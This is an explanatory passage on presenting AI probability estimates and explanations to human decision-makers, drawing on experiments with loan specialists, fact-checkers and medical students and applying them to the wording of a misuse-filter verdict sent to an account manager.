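A precise probability may be more detail than a manager can use well. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 loan specialists to approve or deny real past loan applications, with a bonus for each correct decision. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions. In one, they saw only the application. In another, they also saw an AI model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they saw only whether that score was above or below a threshold.

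| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Less information led to better decisions because specialists gave too much weight to their own impressions. A specialist with doubts about an applicant might reject them at a score of 55, although approval was still the better choice. A message that the score was "above 50" put that applicant in the same group as those with scores of 90, and the specialist was more likely to approve. The threshold had to match the point at which the best decision changed. Thresholds of 30 and 70 were no better than having no AI.

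The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, and they would have been right 82% of the time if they had always followed it. A reviewer who can read the rest of a conversation may have useful information that the detectors lack.

In the first stage of their experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) had 1,501 participants each judge whether 30 statements were true or false. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not do. They did better than the AI when it was unsure, judging 62% of statements correctly when its probability was 50%. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

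People in this experiment gave the AI's figure about the right weight but were too sure of their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's figure indicated certainty than when it was 50%.

In the second stage, new participants tried several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
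| People decide with the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide with one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Simplifying the probability to three levels, which averaged 24%, 57% and 81%, didn't make decisions worse, but it also didn't improve them as it had for the loan specialists, perhaps because each level still came with a number instead of a recommendation. The two experiments suggest that a company loses little by giving managers a few categories if the boundaries match the actions available, but they don't show that it should hide the probability.

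How decisions were divided between people and the AI mattered more than the display. Letting the AI decide when it was confident improved accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, although this assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still decide some cases under the best arrangement, but this would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

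A message rated 26% falls in the range where participants did slightly worse than the AI. At the lowest of the three levels, they were right about 73% of the time, but they would have been right 76% of the time if they had called every statement false. So asking the manager to think harder about the same message is unlikely to help much. Review is worthwhile if the reviewer has information that the filters didn't.

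### Explanations that make any verdict persuasive

The company could also explain why the filters flagged the message. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested explanations on 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases, divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o and then revised the figures. Some students also saw the reasons for the advice, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis.

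Explanations raised the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. Wrong advice did the most harm to students whose first diagnosis was right. They ended up giving the correct diagnosis a probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

Wrong advice from the AI did less harm when students saw its probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single recommendation. Without explanations, students who saw the probabilities gave the correct diagnosis 18.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for those who saw one recommendation. Adding an explanation cut the 18.2% to 11.6%, removing most of the advantage.

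Explanations helped overall because the AI was right in about 73% of cases. With a gain of 6.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.9 when it was wrong, they would help on balance only if the advice was right more than about 44% of the time. The slightly different effects in the paper's abstract would put this break-even point at 52%. If the company explained why the filters had flagged the network question, it would be supporting an answer that is right only 26% of the time. The break-even point could be different for account managers than for medical students, but 26% is well below both figures.

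Mishra and colleagues also tested explanations in their experiment on car prices. Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice. The researchers suggest that people couldn't use the explanations to check whether the advice was correct. They cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help most when people can use them to verify an answer. A list of suspicious words in the network question wouldn't help people verify the verdict, but a link to the rest of the conversation might.

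### Two verdicts for the network question

A company could easily send the manager this verdict:

> 2 of 3 detectors confirm misuse.

The word "confirm" is far too strong, since about three in four messages with this result are harmless. "2 of 3" looks like a 67% chance. The verdict also leaves out the uncertainty and any option for the manager other than suspending the account.

A better version might read:

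> This message should go to a reviewer, and the account should stay open. Reviewers checked 100 earlier messages with the same filter results and found that 26 were misuse and 74 were harmless. The true share of misuse among such messages is probably between 18% and 35%, and review is the right step anywhere in that range. The main weakness is that only 8 of those 100 messages were about network security, so the figure may not fit this one. The rest of the conversation and the user's earlier messages have not been checked. A reviewer will read the whole conversation within one working day, and the user's record will carry no mark until then.

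Experiments support some of these choices, while others rest on judgment:

| Choice | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend an action | A signal that matched the decision helped the loan specialists of Dreyfuss and Hoong | Experiment; putting the action first is judgment |
| Give the answer, not error rates | Most people can't work it out, even from counts | Experiments |
| Write "26" as a count and add the 74 | The count names the group, and the 74 may stop readers from seeing only the misuse | Judgment |
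| Give a range | van der Bles and colleagues found that it costs little trust | Experiments on trust; its effect on decisions is unknown |
| Put the main weakness in its own sentence | ODNI separates likelihood from confidence | Professional practice |
| List what nobody checked | The reviewer can start there | Judgment |
| Leave out the filters' reasons | Khanna and colleagues found that reasons made wrong advice more persuasive | Experiment |
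| Leave out the vote count | A count may persuade people without helping them to spot errors | Experiments and judgment |

The better verdict is much longer, and a busy manager may read only its first line. That line must therefore be safe to follow on its own.

### Testing the wording

The company should not choose a format by asking managers which one they like. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* found that almost 30% of people understood test results given as counts, while almost nobody understood results given as percentages. Yet people rated the two formats about equally useful. About half of the loan specialists who did best with an above-or-below signal preferred the full score.

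It can instead compare wordings on known past messages, using the same randomised test it would use for the vote count, and record what managers do. It can also ask managers how many of 100 such messages they think are misuse. A manager who answers 67 has mistaken the vote count for a probability.

The company can then score the decisions with its own costs. Suppose again that a miss is as bad as 20 reviews and a wrongful suspension as bad as 10. For a message with a 26% chance of misuse, suspending the account has an expected cost of 7.4 reviews, doing nothing 5.2 and sending it to review 1. If managers who see "2 of 3 detectors confirm misuse" suspend 40% of these accounts and send the rest to review, the average cost is about 3.6 reviews. It falls to about 1.6 if managers who see the longer verdict suspend only 10%.

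The test should also include messages with three flags and with none, since a wording that makes managers cautious about split results might also make them ignore strong ones. The company should also compare both groups' decisions with carrying out the recommended action automatically. If the automatic action costs less than either group's decisions, better wording won't be enough, and the company should ask what the manager's decision adds.
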